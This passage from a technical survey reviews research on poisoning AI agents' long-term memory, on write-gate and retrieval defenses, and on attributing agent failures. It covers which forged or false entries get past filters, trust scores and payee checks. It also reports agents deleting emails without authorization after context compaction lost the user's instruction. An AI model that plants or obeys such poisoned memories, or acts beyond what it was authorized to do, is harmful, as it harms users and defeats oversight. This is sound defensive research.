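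MemTX beat all eight comparison methods on four of five models, tied with the best on the fifth, and allowed no harmful action on any of them. The main suite had 60 traps and 30 ordinary tasks, so a system could not win by refusing everything. A harder suite added 56 cases, grouped so that each group requires one part of MemTX. The results show that the parts work, but they reveal little about how often a deployed agent would need them.

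### Checking a memory against what ran

A few kinds of claim can be judged by better evidence than their source. If a memory entry says that the agent has already checked something, the harness may have a record of whether the check took place. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) uses such records to defend against forged notes that tell an agent to skip a safety step because it is already done.

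The system leaves the memory alone and keeps a second log, which only the code that carries out actions can write. When the agent proposes to skip a step for some subject, such as validating a particular source, a program checks the log for a record of that step and subject. If there is none, the agent must perform the step.

The tests covered inserting a medical record, answering a question and finalizing a purchase after confirming it with the user. Reworded forgeries fooled GPT-4o in 295 of 300 trials without a defense and in all 300 with a filter for suspicious wording. None succeeded against the execution log, and the log never blocked a skip that a real event supported.

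Rahman and Kim also found that the forgeries worked less often on the small Llama-3.1-8B (44%) than on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini (98%), and concluded that the threat grows with capability. Three models are weak evidence of a trend, and all three are well behind those of 2026. The defense doesn't depend on this trend, because the program never uses the model's judgment of the note.

The property guarantees only that the step ran. As defined, a log entry contains the action, the subject and its position in the sequence, but not the result. Unless the code logs only successful checks, a validation that ran and failed would also let the agent skip the next one. The method also can't help with most facts, such as whether a vendor is approved, because the harness never executed anything that would make them true.

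### The purchase at two gates

With the firewall of Xu and colleagues, the vendor's page arrives through the browser in March and gets the label "external". The assistant's memory entry about regulated data keeps that label, however confident its wording. The assistant can still read the entry when it compares vendors. When it proposes the order in April, the gate stops the order and asks the employee to confirm it, because a purchase needs user confirmation, the entry has only external authority, and her request named no vendor.

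She has never seen the vendor's page, so if the request shows only a vendor and a price, she will probably confirm, and the hospital will end up with the same contract. The guarantee still holds, because the vendor's page did not authorize the purchase by itself. To prevent the mistake, the hospital would have to show her where the approval claim came from or require confirmation from the purchasing office. The tested policy treats all user confirmations alike, and Xu and colleagues mention narrower confirmations as an extension.

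MemTX would probably allow the order. A vendor's website has little authority, so the entry's acceptance depends on the writer's confidence, and a model that has just read a plain statement on an official page is likely to report high confidence. The claim is also current, conflicts with nothing in the store, and doesn't derive from anything that has been revoked, so the system commits it. In April no tentative records are pending, so the order goes ahead in the lower risk tiers.

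The advantage comes in May, when the purchasing office learns that the vendor has no such approval. If the office revokes the entry, MemTX quarantines any vendor comparison based on it and, if a link from the entry to the order was recorded, flags the April order as an effect that needs attention. If the office only stores a correction, the correction displaces the old entry because it has higher authority, but it doesn't start a repair. In the protocol as described, only a revocation or an aborted transaction does.

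### Correct labels on false content

A source label records who made a claim, so a false claim can carry a correct label. Suppose the vendor's website gives the correct price, and the purchasing office's list of approved vendors is out of date. Every gate in this section that ranks sources would still meet its guarantee while giving the outdated list more authority than the correct price.

*Structural Write-Path Control for Non-Formation in Agent Persistent Memory* reports that, in tests of Mediated Write-Path, the gate committed every harmful entry that was compatible with its source and free of suspicious keywords. The gate accepted these entries because they met its conditions.

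Requiring more than one source to confirm a value reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. Louck tested what happens when a trusted source confirms the attacker's value. When the gate required two confirmations, no attacks succeeded with one compromised source, but 67% succeeded with two independent ones. When the two compromised sources shared a provider, 67% of attacks also succeeded if the gate counted them separately, but none did if it counted them as one.

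Some claims can be tested, for example by running code or looking up an approval in a register. In Shah and Kathrotia's list of checks for each step in a harness, a deterministic check is enough to establish the source of a memory write. Checking whether the write is true requires a conclusive test, and they consider this an open problem where no such test exists. Office and web tasks rarely have one. Even where a test exists, code that passes it may still contain a vulnerability.

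*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking content as well as source. Its conceptual framework, Stability and Safety-Governed Memory (SSGM), would check a new memory for consistency, apply access rules and account for the memory's age before the agent consolidates it. A consistency check could catch a claim that contradicts stored memories, but the assistant had none on the subject when it stored the vendor's claim.

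For aging, SSGM adopts a formula from earlier work:

*w* = exp(−(Δτ/η)<sup>κ</sup>)

Here Δτ is the time since the agent last retrieved the entry, η sets how fast relevance fades, and κ sets the shape of the curve. With η at 30 days and κ at 2, an entry that the agent has not retrieved for five weeks has a relevance of about 0.26, and the system archives it if the threshold is higher. But Δτ resets to zero at each successful retrieval. If the assistant consulted the vendor's claim every week, the claim's relevance would never fall below about 0.95, whether or not the claim was true.

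## Attack experiments: what write gates stop and what they cost

A gate can meet its guarantee and still admit a false entry, so the hospital can't judge how much protection it would get from the guarantee alone. Protection also depends on which attacks people try, how the agent reads its memory, and how many useful entries the gate rejects. Several studies from 2026 measure this by attacking agents' memories, and one measures the downsides of defenses when nobody attacks. In these tests, checks on the write path stop crude attacks fairly well. But a low rate of successful attacks doesn't by itself show that a defense is useful, because a memory that stores nothing can beat any working defense on that measure.

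### Nine weaknesses and six attacks

Dash and colleagues trace the problems with the four write channels to nine weaknesses.

| Where | Weakness | Write channels it opens |
|---|---|---|
| Model | It can't reliably separate instructions from data | Explicit instruction |
| Model | It can't reliably tell which source a statement came from | Standing policy, compaction |
| Prompts | The criteria for saving something are vague | Standing policy |
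| Prompts | The compaction prompt treats all sources alike | Compaction |
| System | Nothing checks an entry between the decision to write and storage | All except skills |
| System | All sources share one context window | All except skills |
| System | Outside content can bring on compaction | Compaction |
| System | Nothing inspects a new skill | Skills |
| System | The agent revises its own skills and builds on steps that ran without error | Skills |

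The last weakness can grow with use. If a planted step in a skill runs without an error, the next revision treats the step as sound, and later steps may come to depend on it.

Their benchmark, MPBench, contains 3,240 attack cases. In each, the agent does an ordinary task, such as handling email, that involves content an outsider has tampered with. The outsider has no direct access to the memory, the system prompt or the user's messages. After the task, a language model acting as judge searches the memory store for the planted instruction or a paraphrase of it. If it finds either, a new session receives a related request, and the judge checks whether the response follows the instruction. Both agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, ran with default settings on the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B.

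In the table, "stored" is the share of all cases in which the planted content reached memory. "Then used" is the share of those stored entries that affected the later session.

| Planted content | Signal | OpenClaw: stored | Then used | Hermes: stored | Then used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A direct instruction to remember something | Strong | 18.3% | 44.2% | 42.7% | 86.3% |
| An instruction that a common reply from the user sets off | Strong | 67.9% | 13.8% | 76.0% | 92.8% |
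| A claim repeated until a summary keeps it | Strong | 45.1% | 11.3% | 85.2% | 69.9% |
| A false statement phrased as ordinary fact or policy | Weak | 8.3% | 5.9% | 64.5% | 42.1% |
| An invented record of a past success | Weak | 31.7% | 11.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% |
| A task that leads the agent to write a harmful skill | Weak | n/a | n/a | 58.3% | 61.7% |

The two headline figures are an attack success rate of 50.46% and a "retrieval success rate" of 41.05%, which counts only the cases in which the write had already succeeded. Both are averages of two very different agents. The chance that an attack works from start to finish is about 5% on OpenClaw and 43% on Hermes, calculated by multiplying the two rates within each class and then averaging the classes.

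Hermes stored planted content about twice as often as OpenClaw, and its stored entries were nearly four times as likely to affect a later session. Dash and colleagues attribute the second difference to Hermes loading its memory into every session. If they are right, a team could remove much of the risk without a write gate by changing how the agent reads memory. The hospital's vendor entry most resembles the case in the fourth row, where the two agents differ most.

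### What filters for hostile instructions miss

*Prompt injection* means hiding instructions in content that an agent will read. Many products include filters for it, which look for what Dash and colleagues call a strong signal, meaning wording or repetition that a program could spot in the raw text. A weak-signal attack has no such marks and reads like normal content, as the vendor's claim did.

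PromptArmor, the best of four filters, caught 84.4% of strong-signal attacks and 42.5% of weak-signal ones, and falsely flagged 1.0% of harmless inputs. Another filter, DataFilter, flagged harmless inputs more than twice as often as attacks. These figures come from scoring the filters on inputs, so they don't show how much a filter would reduce the 43% on Hermes.

In tests by Dash and colleagues, retraining a filter called PIGuard on memory attacks raised the share of weak-signal attacks it caught from 18.3% to 46.7%, with false alarms on 5.3% of harmless inputs. These results only partly support their conclusion that weak-signal attacks are indistinguishable from legitimate content, because the filter could not have separated the two kinds of text this well if they were identical. Perhaps the benchmark's weak-signal attacks share a style that real attackers could avoid.

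*Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) supports the broader point more strongly. It tested Aegis, Karunanidhi's own memory product, loaded with long conversations from the LongMemEval benchmark. For each of 120 questions, a language model was given the question and its true answer, then wrote three short exchanges asserting a false answer. These 360 false memories made up 1.2% of the store.

Aegis's screening refused none of them, and the share of correct answers fell from 85.0% to 30.0%. The same screening had caught 83.2% of hidden instructions in a separate test. (The paper's abstract pairs that figure with false alarms on 1.5% of harmless text containing suspicious words, but the 1.5% belongs to a simpler version that caught 62.0%. The full version's rate was 3.5%.)

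Karunanidhi argues that a filter that reads only the new text can't generally do better, since it would need to know the true answer. That seems right, but Aegis already held the conversations containing the true answers, so a gate could have checked each new entry against them.

### Comparing new entries with old ones

Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, tested a gate of that kind among a dozen defenses. Their benchmark has 1,227 cases at three levels of difficulty:

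- A *direct* attack plants one record that is harmful by itself.
- A *split* attack plants several records that look harmless separately and mislead the model only when it retrieves them together.
- A *dormant* attack plants a record that has no effect until a particular situation arises, such as the end of the month.

The table shows how often the model's later answer matched the attacker's aim, averaged over ten models and three simple kinds of store.

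| Defense | Acts at | Direct | Split | Dormant | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% | 62.6% |
| Rank by source | Retrieval | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% | 52.4% |
| Compare with trusted memories | Writing | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% | 20.1% |
| Reject unusual entries | Writing | 41.1% | 20.4% | 54.1% | 43.4% |
| The three above combined | Both | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% | 10.7% |
| A small language model judges each entry | Writing | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% | 17.8% |

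The comparison with trusted memories uses a simple score:

risk = 0.45 · overlap + 0.35 · mismatch + 0.20 · update

*Overlap* measures how many words the new entry shares with a trusted memory. *Mismatch* is high if the two differ on a detail such as an address, and *update* is high if the entry contains words like "replace". The gate rejects an entry whose risk exceeds 0.58.

The vendor's claim contains no address and no word of that kind, so its risk could not exceed 0.45, and this gate would have stored it. The gate works well against direct attacks because they typically overwrite something the store already contains.

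Split and dormant attacks are harder to stop on the write path because a gate checks one record at a time and can't take later requests into account. Ranking by source helps against split attacks, probably because the model receives only three records per request. A split attack fails if any fragment drops out of the top three, whereas a direct attack needs only one record to stay in.

Comparing entries with trusted memories prevented nearly two thirds of the dormant attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, compared with nine in ten direct ones. Gao and colleagues are therefore putting it somewhat too strongly when they call dormant attacks a structural blind spot of write-time defenses. But averaged over those defenses, 47% of dormant attacks still reached the store, were retrieved and moved the answer towards the attacker's aim.

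Rerunning requests without the planted records confirmed the cause. When those records had reached the model, removing them cut corrupted answers to 3% or less at every level.

### The gate that rejects everything

One control in *MemPoison* rejects every proposed memory update, so it blocked 100% of the attacks. Only 3.7% of answers matched the attacker's aim, and those can't have come from stored poison. This attack success rate was lower than that of every defense in the table. But the tasks depended on a legitimate update, and the agent got only 2.2% of them right.

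The main comparison would not have exposed this problem. Its questions cover only harmless background loaded before the task, and the first three filters in the table let that background in unchecked. Accuracy without an attack stayed near 94% for almost every defense, but a gate that refused every update after the background was loaded would probably have scored about the same.

The thresholds are a better guide to how many legitimate memories the gates would refuse. Gao and colleagues set the adjustable thresholds aiming to keep 85% of legitimate memories in a separate sample, which would mean refusing about one in seven.

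Attack success can also make a bad result look good. As Karunanidhi points out, planted text can crowd out the true evidence without leading the model to give the false answer. The model then outputs "I don't know", and the attack counts as a failure, although the memory has become useless for that question. *Utility Under Attack* uses an alternative measure, the share of normal accuracy that survives, which was 35% for Aegis without a ranking defense (30.0 divided by 85.0).

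Most teams want something between storing everything and storing nothing. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) proposes AM-Sentry, a defense with adjustable strictness. It has three policies for what the agent may save and an optional screen that removes suspicious entries at retrieval, giving teams six configurations to choose from.

Torres and colleagues test an attack that arrives by email and needs no access to the agent. Without a defense, agents stored the planted content about 98% of the time, and it took effect later about 60% of the time. They report that AM-Sentry sharply reduced the attack's success with little loss of performance on recall and office tasks. Testing every configuration on both attack success and task performance is the right approach, because otherwise the strictest policy might look best simply by saving the least.

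### Why a score for the source can fail

If a gate can't recognize a false statement, the system can still rank statements from less trusted sources lower at retrieval. Aegis does this by adding a score for the source. Leaving out three other terms, its formula is

score = *w*<sub>s</sub> · similarity + *w*<sub>t</sub> · trust

where trust is 0 for untrusted sources and 0.7 for the user's own conversations. The product shipped with *w*<sub>s</sub> at 0.60 and *w*<sub>t</sub> at 0.15. A trusted record therefore gets a bonus of 0.15 × 0.7 = 0.105, and an untrusted record can make up for it by being 0.105/0.60 = 0.175 more similar to the question. The false memories reused the wording of the questions, which gave them an advantage of 0.32.

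The defense had almost no effect. The agent answered 38 of the 120 questions correctly with it and 36 without it. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about four times in five (p = 0.80). The three false memories still took three of the fifteen places in the retrieved context.

Karunanidhi then changed the weights to 0.45 for similarity and 0.35 for trust, so an untrusted record now needed a similarity advantage of 0.544. Correct answers rose to 47.5%, but the new weights created a different problem, which hypothetical similarity scores can illustrate.

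| Record | Similarity | Score with shipped weights | Score with changed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted, relevant | 0.50 | 0.405 | 0.470 |
| Untrusted, close match | 0.82 | 0.492 | 0.369 |
| Trusted, barely relevant | 0.35 | 0.315 | 0.403 |

The shipped weights rank the untrusted record first, while the changed weights rank it last, behind a record that has little to do with the question. When a memory's records cover similar topics, their similarity scores are close together, so an untrusted record can hardly ever lead by 0.544. There are about 250 exchanges per question and only fifteen places, so trusted records of little relevance can fill them all.

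To measure the harm, Karunanidhi marked the true evidence as untrusted and ran the test without an attack. None of the evidence reached the model, and correct answers fell from 103 of 120 to 5. The model nearly always said that it didn't know, so the failure was at least visible. For the hospital, this setting could be as harmful as rejecting everything from vendors' websites. Yet in the earlier attack test, false memories still made up 8.8% of the retrieved context under this setting.

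In a third test, about 19% of the store was harmless untrusted content that was not needed to answer any question. The changed weights raised accuracy under attack from 31.7% to 70.0%, partly because they also removed distracting material. How much a source score lowers accuracy therefore depends on how much of the useful information comes from untrusted sources.

Karunanidhi argues that no weight works for this kind of memory, but the tests covered only two settings and do not establish this. A weight between the two could work if true but untrusted evidence scored more than 0.32 higher in similarity than the fifteenth-best trusted record, which is unlikely when similarities are close together.

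The proposed alternative, which Karunanidhi hasn't built, is a cap on how many places untrusted content may take. A cap of three would change nothing against this attack. A cap of one would still let a false statement through, but would leave more room for the true evidence.

### What defenses cost when nobody attacks

Most of what an agent reads is harmless, and a defense has to process all of it. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) tested four simple defenses on five LoCoMo conversations that contained no attacks. The agent used Mem0 and answered 255 questions three times under each defense.

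| Defense | Withheld | Extra tokens | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search each turn for suspicious phrases | Nothing | 0% | +0.7 points |
| Block turns that didn't come from the user | Nothing | 0% | +0.8 points |
| Language model screens each turn before storage | 0.4% of turns | 1.5% | +4.7 points |
| Language model screens each retrieved memory | 2.2% of judgments | 3.0% | +0.6 points |
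| All four | 0.4% of turns, 1.3% of judgments | 4.5% | +4.7 points |

None of the defenses detectably reduced accuracy, but the test could easily miss a loss of one or two points. Bhowmik doesn't count the two gains of 4.7 points as benefits, because blocking a turn changes which memories the system extracts afterwards, and such differences can raise or lower accuracy. In one conversation, accuracy changed by nine points even though the defense had blocked nothing.

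The second row doesn't measure the drawbacks of a real source gate. LoCoMo doesn't record where its turns came from, so the program treated them all as the user's, and the defense could never trigger.

Accuracy also understates the harm. The screen at retrieval withheld at least one memory from 14.9% of questions. An outside annotator reviewed 50 of these removals, with Bhowmik deciding four unclear cases, and found only two justified by the memory's content. Another 26 removed something relevant to the question, though a correct answer became wrong in only three of those cases. The screen was given each memory without the question or the original turn, which probably explains many of the mistakes. The same removals might do more harm on harder tasks, where the agent has less spare evidence.

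The token figures depend on how often the agent reads its memory. Screening at retrieval takes ten model calls per question, and the conversations had about one question for every three turns. An agent that reads its memory at every step would use more tokens.

An earlier version of the study reported that this screen reduced accuracy by 4.4 points. That version used different models for the defended and undefended agents, and Bhowmik later traced about two thirds of the loss to that difference. Comparisons between defenses can have the same error when the model also changes.

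### How far the results can be compared

The studies differ in almost everything that affects a success rate.

| Study | Memory | Models | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dash and colleagues | OpenClaw and Hermes | One | Tampers with content the agent reads |
| Gao and colleagues | Three simple stores; Mem0 and MemGPT in a smaller test | Ten | Writes through user messages, tools or other agents |
| Karunanidhi | Aegis | One for answers | Writes through an untrusted source and knows the questions |
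| Torres and colleagues | Five agents | Four | Sends messages to the user |
| Bhowmik | Mem0 | One | None |

Torres and colleagues' 98% storage rate is consistent with MPBench's 50%. They note that agents with long-term memory tend to keep every interaction, whereas OpenClaw and Hermes select what to save.

The attack on Aegis used plain sentences and no repeated attempts, and Karunanidhi describes it as the weakest of its kind. But the program that wrote the false memories had the exact questions and their true answers, so an attacker who could only guess the topics would probably do less damage.

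Two studies of ranking by source agree more than their headline results suggest. Gao and colleagues multiply the relevance score by a weight for the source, while Aegis adds a separate score. Multiplying lowered the attack success rate by ten percentage points overall, but by less than two for direct attacks, which most resemble Karunanidhi's. At its original settings, neither method did much against false records that are harmful by themselves.

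The search method can affect an attack's success as much as many of the defenses do. In the tests on Mem0 with 500 stored records, about 21% of answers matched the attacker's aim when the system searched by embeddings alone, and roughly twice as many did when it combined embeddings with keywords. Searching by embeddings alone also gave better accuracy in these tests when there was no attack.

The choice of model mattered less in *MemPoison*. Without a defense, attack success ranged from 54.7% on GPT-4o to 66.9% on GPT-5, with no sign that newer models resist better. All ten models tested are behind the leading models of late 2026, so the figures may not apply to current products.

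The small losses Bhowmik measured can't be assumed to apply to the defenses whose protection was measured elsewhere, because those are different programs and Bhowmik's were deliberately minimal. To choose a gate, the hospital would need to know how many false approvals it stops and how many correct prices and delivery times it loses, both measured for the same gate on the hospital's own purchasing work.

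## Experiments on finding causes in agent traces

If a false entry gets past the hospital's gate, someone has to work out which step led to the wrong order. Tools for finding that step perform poorly when they have only an ordinary log of messages and tool calls. They do much better when the harness also records how content moves between the prompt, the memory and the server, but the evidence for this comes from runs with planted faults.

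### Naming the failing step from a log

Experiments usually start with two benchmarks from 2025, Who&When and TRAIL. Who&When contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, according to *FALAT* (2026), which tests a later method on it. Human annotators marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. Shah and Kathrotia report that the best of three initial methods found the decisive step in only 14.2% of cases. They add that models with long context windows also did poorly on TRAIL, a set of traces in which people had marked the errors.

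*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the target as the earliest step whose error causes the failure. The usual score requires an exact match, so an answer one step off counts as wrong. Naming the responsible agent is easier because the same agent may take many turns. The table shows results on intact logs from *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026).

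| Method | How the model reads the log | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | The whole log in one pass | 54.3% | 12.5% |
| Step by step | One step after another | 35.2% | 25.5% |
| Binary search | Repeatedly choosing the half that contains the error | 44.1% | 24.0% |

The method that identified the agent most accurately was the least accurate at identifying the step. These figures differ enough from the original 14.2% that small gains between papers may mean little.

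Newer models alone have not solved the problem. *ReCast* (2026) tested the step-by-step method with three 2026 models (Qwen3.5-27B, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash) on Who&When and a newer benchmark, TraceElephant. The method found the right step in 11% to 32% of cases, depending on the model and the benchmark. The comparison left out the leading models of autumn 2026 and used a simple prompting method, so these figures are not an upper limit. Shah and Kathrotia report that DeFA, which traces a failure backwards through a graph of dependencies, had the highest accuracy among the methods its developers compared on Who&When. It is hard to name a current best score because teams use different models, subsets and rules.

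The benchmarks are easier than real investigations in that they supply the correct answer to each task, which an investigator often lacks, as *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out. Some test runs also contain clues that no real log would have. For example, a later benchmark, Who&When Pro, includes planted errors, and *BLADE* (2026) had to remove data that revealed where they were.

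The hospital's case would be even harder, because the decisive error was storing the vendor's claim in March, and a method that reads only the April log can't identify it. Even people with a full log may disagree about the cause. Shah and Kathrotia describe a study of coding agents that produced insecure repairs, where the problem rarely originated in the edit itself. Judges agreed more about the type of origin than about the exact turn, and agreed least when the trace contained only the final file.

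### Replay with one step changed

*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) calls for changing something and running the agent again to test whether a step caused the failure. Reading a log can't test this.

*AgenTracer* (2025) uses this approach to locate decisive errors. In outline, the procedure is:

1. Take a failed run and choose a candidate step.
2. Replace the agent's action at that step and let the run continue from there.
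3. If the altered run succeeds, treat the failure as dependent on that action. The decisive error is the earliest step that passes this test.

Most of the work in testing a step is continuing the run from there. In a 40-step run, testing step 10 takes 30 further steps. Testing every step takes 780, or about 20 per test, not counting repeats to allow for randomness. An investigator who starts from the first step and works forwards can stop at the first success, which takes 345 further steps in total if the success comes at step 10.

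AgenTracer trains a model to predict which agent and step caused a failure. According to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026), the training set had about 2,500 failed runs with labels on individual steps, and the base model was Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. During training, the model outputs several pairs of agent and step for each run, and pairs that match the label earn a higher reward. The trained model predicts a step from a log without rerunning anything, so its answer is an inferred link, even where the training labels came from experiments. A team could use it to choose which steps to replay.

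*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) instead changes a step by drawing a new action from the same model in the same situation, then measures how much the distribution of outcomes shifts. Rerunning an early step also reruns everything after it, so a different outcome may come from randomness in the later steps. The method includes a rule for locating the cause despite this randomness.

Resampling an action tests whether that particular draw mattered, but it reveals little about the information behind the draw. If the hospital's assistant picks the same vendor every time it sees the stored entry, resampling the choice changes nothing, and the step appears to have no effect. An investigator has to remove the entry to find that it was decisive.

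*Causal Agent Replay* also uses Shapley values to handle causes that interact. An element's Shapley value is the average change in the outcome when it is added to the elements before it, taken over every possible order. If either of two stored entries is enough to cause the outcome, whichever is added first contributes 1 and the other contributes 0, so each has a value of 0.5, even though removing only one would change nothing. The number of orders grows very fast with the number of elements, so programs usually sample them. The validation used synthetic runs with known causes, so it doesn't show how well the method works on real failures.

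### Following labels through a run

*Information-flow control* tracks content while the agent is working, so it needs no rerun. The harness labels each piece of content, passes the label to whatever the content influences, and checks the label before an action. Of the three security tools from the survey by Wang and colleagues, NeuroTaint tracks the influence of untrusted content, Agent-Sentry tracks the origins of tool arguments, and Fides tracks secrecy and integrity labels, which it checks against a policy before a tool call.

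Labels are easy to keep while ordinary code moves the data, but this gets harder once a model rewrites the data. If a model reads a vendor's page and writes "this option meets our requirements", no string in the new sentence matches the page, and the sentence may depend on anything in the context window.

If everything the model writes received the lowest trust level of anything in its context, almost everything would soon be marked untrusted. A harness can instead ask a model which inputs mattered, as the RTBAS system does. Shah and Kathrotia report that RTBAS prevented every targeted attack on AgentDojo with a small loss of usefulness, though attackers can also target the model that judges the inputs.

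Fides can avoid the paraphrase by keeping a tool's output away from the model. The harness stores the output in a variable, and the model passes the variable's name to the next tool without reading the contents. This works for forwarding a file or paying an invoice. It would help the hospital less, because its assistant has to read the vendors' pages to compare them.

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) tests a simple check on the source of a tool call's argument. The study used a monitor to compare two rules on recorded AgentDojo runs. One rule flagged every bank transfer. The narrower rule flagged a transfer only if the payee had never appeared as a sender or recipient in earlier account data. On banking runs by GPT-4o, the narrower rule reduced false alarms on harmless runs from 44% to 24%, but it also reduced the share of successful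 attacks flagged from 79% to 70%. The GPT-4o false alarm rates come from only 25 harmless runs, though across all the models in the collection the narrower rule removed 75 false alarms from 700 runs and added none.

One planted line that looked like an account record made the payee appear known in 94% of the transfers the rule would have flagged. Kekatos and colleagues then changed the rule to accept a payee only if the name came back from a lookup the agent had actually made. None of the planted lines they tried worked against the revised rule, which flagged as many attacks and harmless runs as before. The two rules had identical scores on runs without planted lines, so testing without an attacker would not have revealed the difference. The revised rule still depends on nobody having compromised the lookup tool or forged a matching lookup.

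Compaction can attach the wrong label to text as well as drop a label. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and Codex. In all of them, the harness put the model's summary into the history as a user message. This matters for defenses such as Progent, which derives the agent's permissions from the user's request. In one test, the user had named a payee, but a document gave another account as plain data. After a leading model compacted the history, policies written by one model allowed payment to the document's account in 91% of cases, and policies written by another allowed it in 59%. Policies based on the user's own words never allowed it.

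Progent as shipped derives its policy once per session, so the problem affects the version that Fei and colleagues modified to derive a policy for each request. They made the change because agents completed 68% of later tasks with it and 12% without it.

They also prove a limit on any check that sees only text. Let *p*<sub>L</sub> be the chance that the check accepts a value when a legitimate source wrote the record, and *p*<sub>A</sub> the chance when an attacker did. Then

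*p*<sub>L</sub> − *p*<sub>A</sub> ≤ TV(*P*<sub>L</sub>, *P*<sub>A</sub>)

where *P*<sub>L</sub> and *P*<sub>A</sub> are the distributions of the text in the two cases. TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 if the texts are indistinguishable and 1 if a reader could always tell them apart. If TV is 0.1, a check that accepts 95% of legitimate records must also accept at least 85% of forged ones. Better prompts or models cannot change this, because the missing information is who wrote the text.

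The proposed solution authenticates the user's messages on arrival and carries them unchanged through compaction. The agent still reads the summary, but the policy depends only on the authenticated messages. No attacker action succeeded in 40 attacked runs. When the user lets a document supply a value, the system still has to authenticate the document's source.

### Eight places where state moves

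Shah and Kathrotia argue that ordinary traces are hard to use because they omit what happens when the harness moves content from one place to another. They distinguish four stores:

- *Working context* is the prompt, together with the server's saved calculations for it.
- *Session history* is the full transcript of one run.
- *Persistent memory* is long-term memory.
- The *environment* is whatever the agent acts on, such as files, web pages or applications.

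The harness also needs a separate store for approvals and audit records, which the agent cannot modify. Content moves between the four stores in eight kinds of *transfer*, and Shah and Kathrotia propose a record for each.

| Transfer | What happens | What the harness records | Does a check need a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Tool output enters the prompt | Source, trust and secrecy labels, and the tool call that produced it | No |
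| Context assembly | Rule files, tool descriptions and memories enter the prompt | Fingerprints of what it loaded, and which memories it admitted | No |
| Compaction | A summary replaces older turns | Identifiers and user constraints kept or dropped, with a pointer to the full transcript | For constraints |
| Memory write | Content becomes a memory entry | Source passages, authority label, writer, and the result of any check | For the authority label |
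| Consolidation | The harness merges entries | Source entries, authority label, and entries replaced or revoked | For the authority label |
| Action | The agent changes the environment | Tool, arguments, inputs, approval, time, and how often the agent has used that approval | Only to predict consequences |
| Rollback | The harness restores an earlier state | Identifiers of the restored files, transcript, memory and server state, and effects already committed | No |
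| Delegation | A sub-agent receives part of the task | Task, inputs, permissions passed on, and the result | No |

All eight records have the same basic format. Each lists the identifiers and labels of the transfer's input and output content, so an investigator can follow the chain backwards. Each also names the responsible person or service, lists the checks performed, and contains a hash of the previous record, which helps reveal later changes.

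A transfer can fail in three ways. It can admit unchecked content, as when the hospital's assistant stored the vendor's claim. It can lose something when it rewrites content, such as a user's instruction or, in authority collapse, the limits on a claim's use. It can also restore an earlier state incompletely. Shah and Kathrotia rely on other teams' experiments for evidence that these failures happen. Two of those experiments show why a log of tool calls isn't enough.

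### Instructions lost in compaction

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the survey's, asked an agent to suggest emails to delete and told it not to act until they said so. When the session exceeded 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it, and a scripted message then asked the agent to continue. No message authorized any deletion.

In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted anything before compaction, but it deleted emails after compaction in 30 of them. It did so in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary lost the instruction (37%) and in 2 of the 25 where the summary kept it (8%).

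The researchers also replayed the sessions from the same summaries and mailboxes, changing only the first message after compaction to restate the instruction. Deletions then occurred in 13 sessions. This is good evidence that the missing instruction caused many of the deletions, although the agent sometimes ignored an instruction it had just received.

A log of tool calls would contain only the deletions. The compaction step caused them, but it ran no tool and raised no error. An investigator needs the instructions in force before and after compaction to identify it as the cause, and the proposed compaction record contains both.

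A larger test used 15 handwritten constraints, such as asking to see drafts before the agent sends them. The researchers added each constraint to the first user message of 50 long histories in each of three settings: chat, tool use and research. The compactors kept 17% of the constraints on average, but the results varied widely. Keeping only the last five turns lost nearly every constraint, while GPT-5.4-mini kept between 6.7% and 98%, depending on the setting. Retention was higher with shorter histories, reaching about 90% with 10,000 tokens of tool-use history.

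The constraints in the main test were inserted artificially, so the result on 126 natural constraints from real software requests is a useful check. No compactor kept more than 28.6% of the natural constraints.

A fairly simple remedy is to have a small model read only the user's messages, keep a list of constraints, and add the list to the summary. The model captured 90% to 95% of the constraints in the three settings, and agents then chose the compliant answer in 93% to 96% of test questions. Without the list, they did so in about 54%, which is close to chance because each question had two options.

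### A rejected branch in the server's memory

A language model server can keep a *key-value cache*, or KV cache, of intermediate calculations for text it has already processed, so that it doesn't repeat them on every call. If the user rejects a plan the agent explored, the application can remove the plan from its transcript while the server keeps the cached calculations for it. The model may then act on text that no longer appears in the conversation.

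Zhang and Yang (2026) tested this in *Aborted but Not Forgotten* with an agent that had to deliver a sensitive file to an approved recipient. A rejected branch had named someone else. After the rollback, they gave the model the same new tokens with either the old cache or a cache rebuilt from the cleaned transcript. Any difference in the delivery had to come from the cache.

The experiment covered 63 cases across seven open-weight models, three kinds of carrier for the rejected text, and three levels of emphasis. The file went to the wrong recipient in 25 cases with the old cache and in none with the rebuilt cache. Overwriting the wrong recipient's name in the old prefix with the same number of neutral tokens eliminated all 25 errors, so the length of the cache did not cause them.

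All 25 failures came from four models. Two of them failed in all nine of their cases, one failed in six, and one failed in only one. The other three models never failed. The largest model, with 36 billion parameters, was among those three, but size did not predict which models failed.

This problem could mislead even a careful investigator. Replaying the saved transcript would build a fresh cache and deliver the file correctly, which would seem to rule out the rejected branch as the cause. To avoid this mistake, the investigator would need to know that the original run had continued with the old cache. Shah and Kathrotia therefore want the rollback record to tie the restored transcript to a cache identifier.

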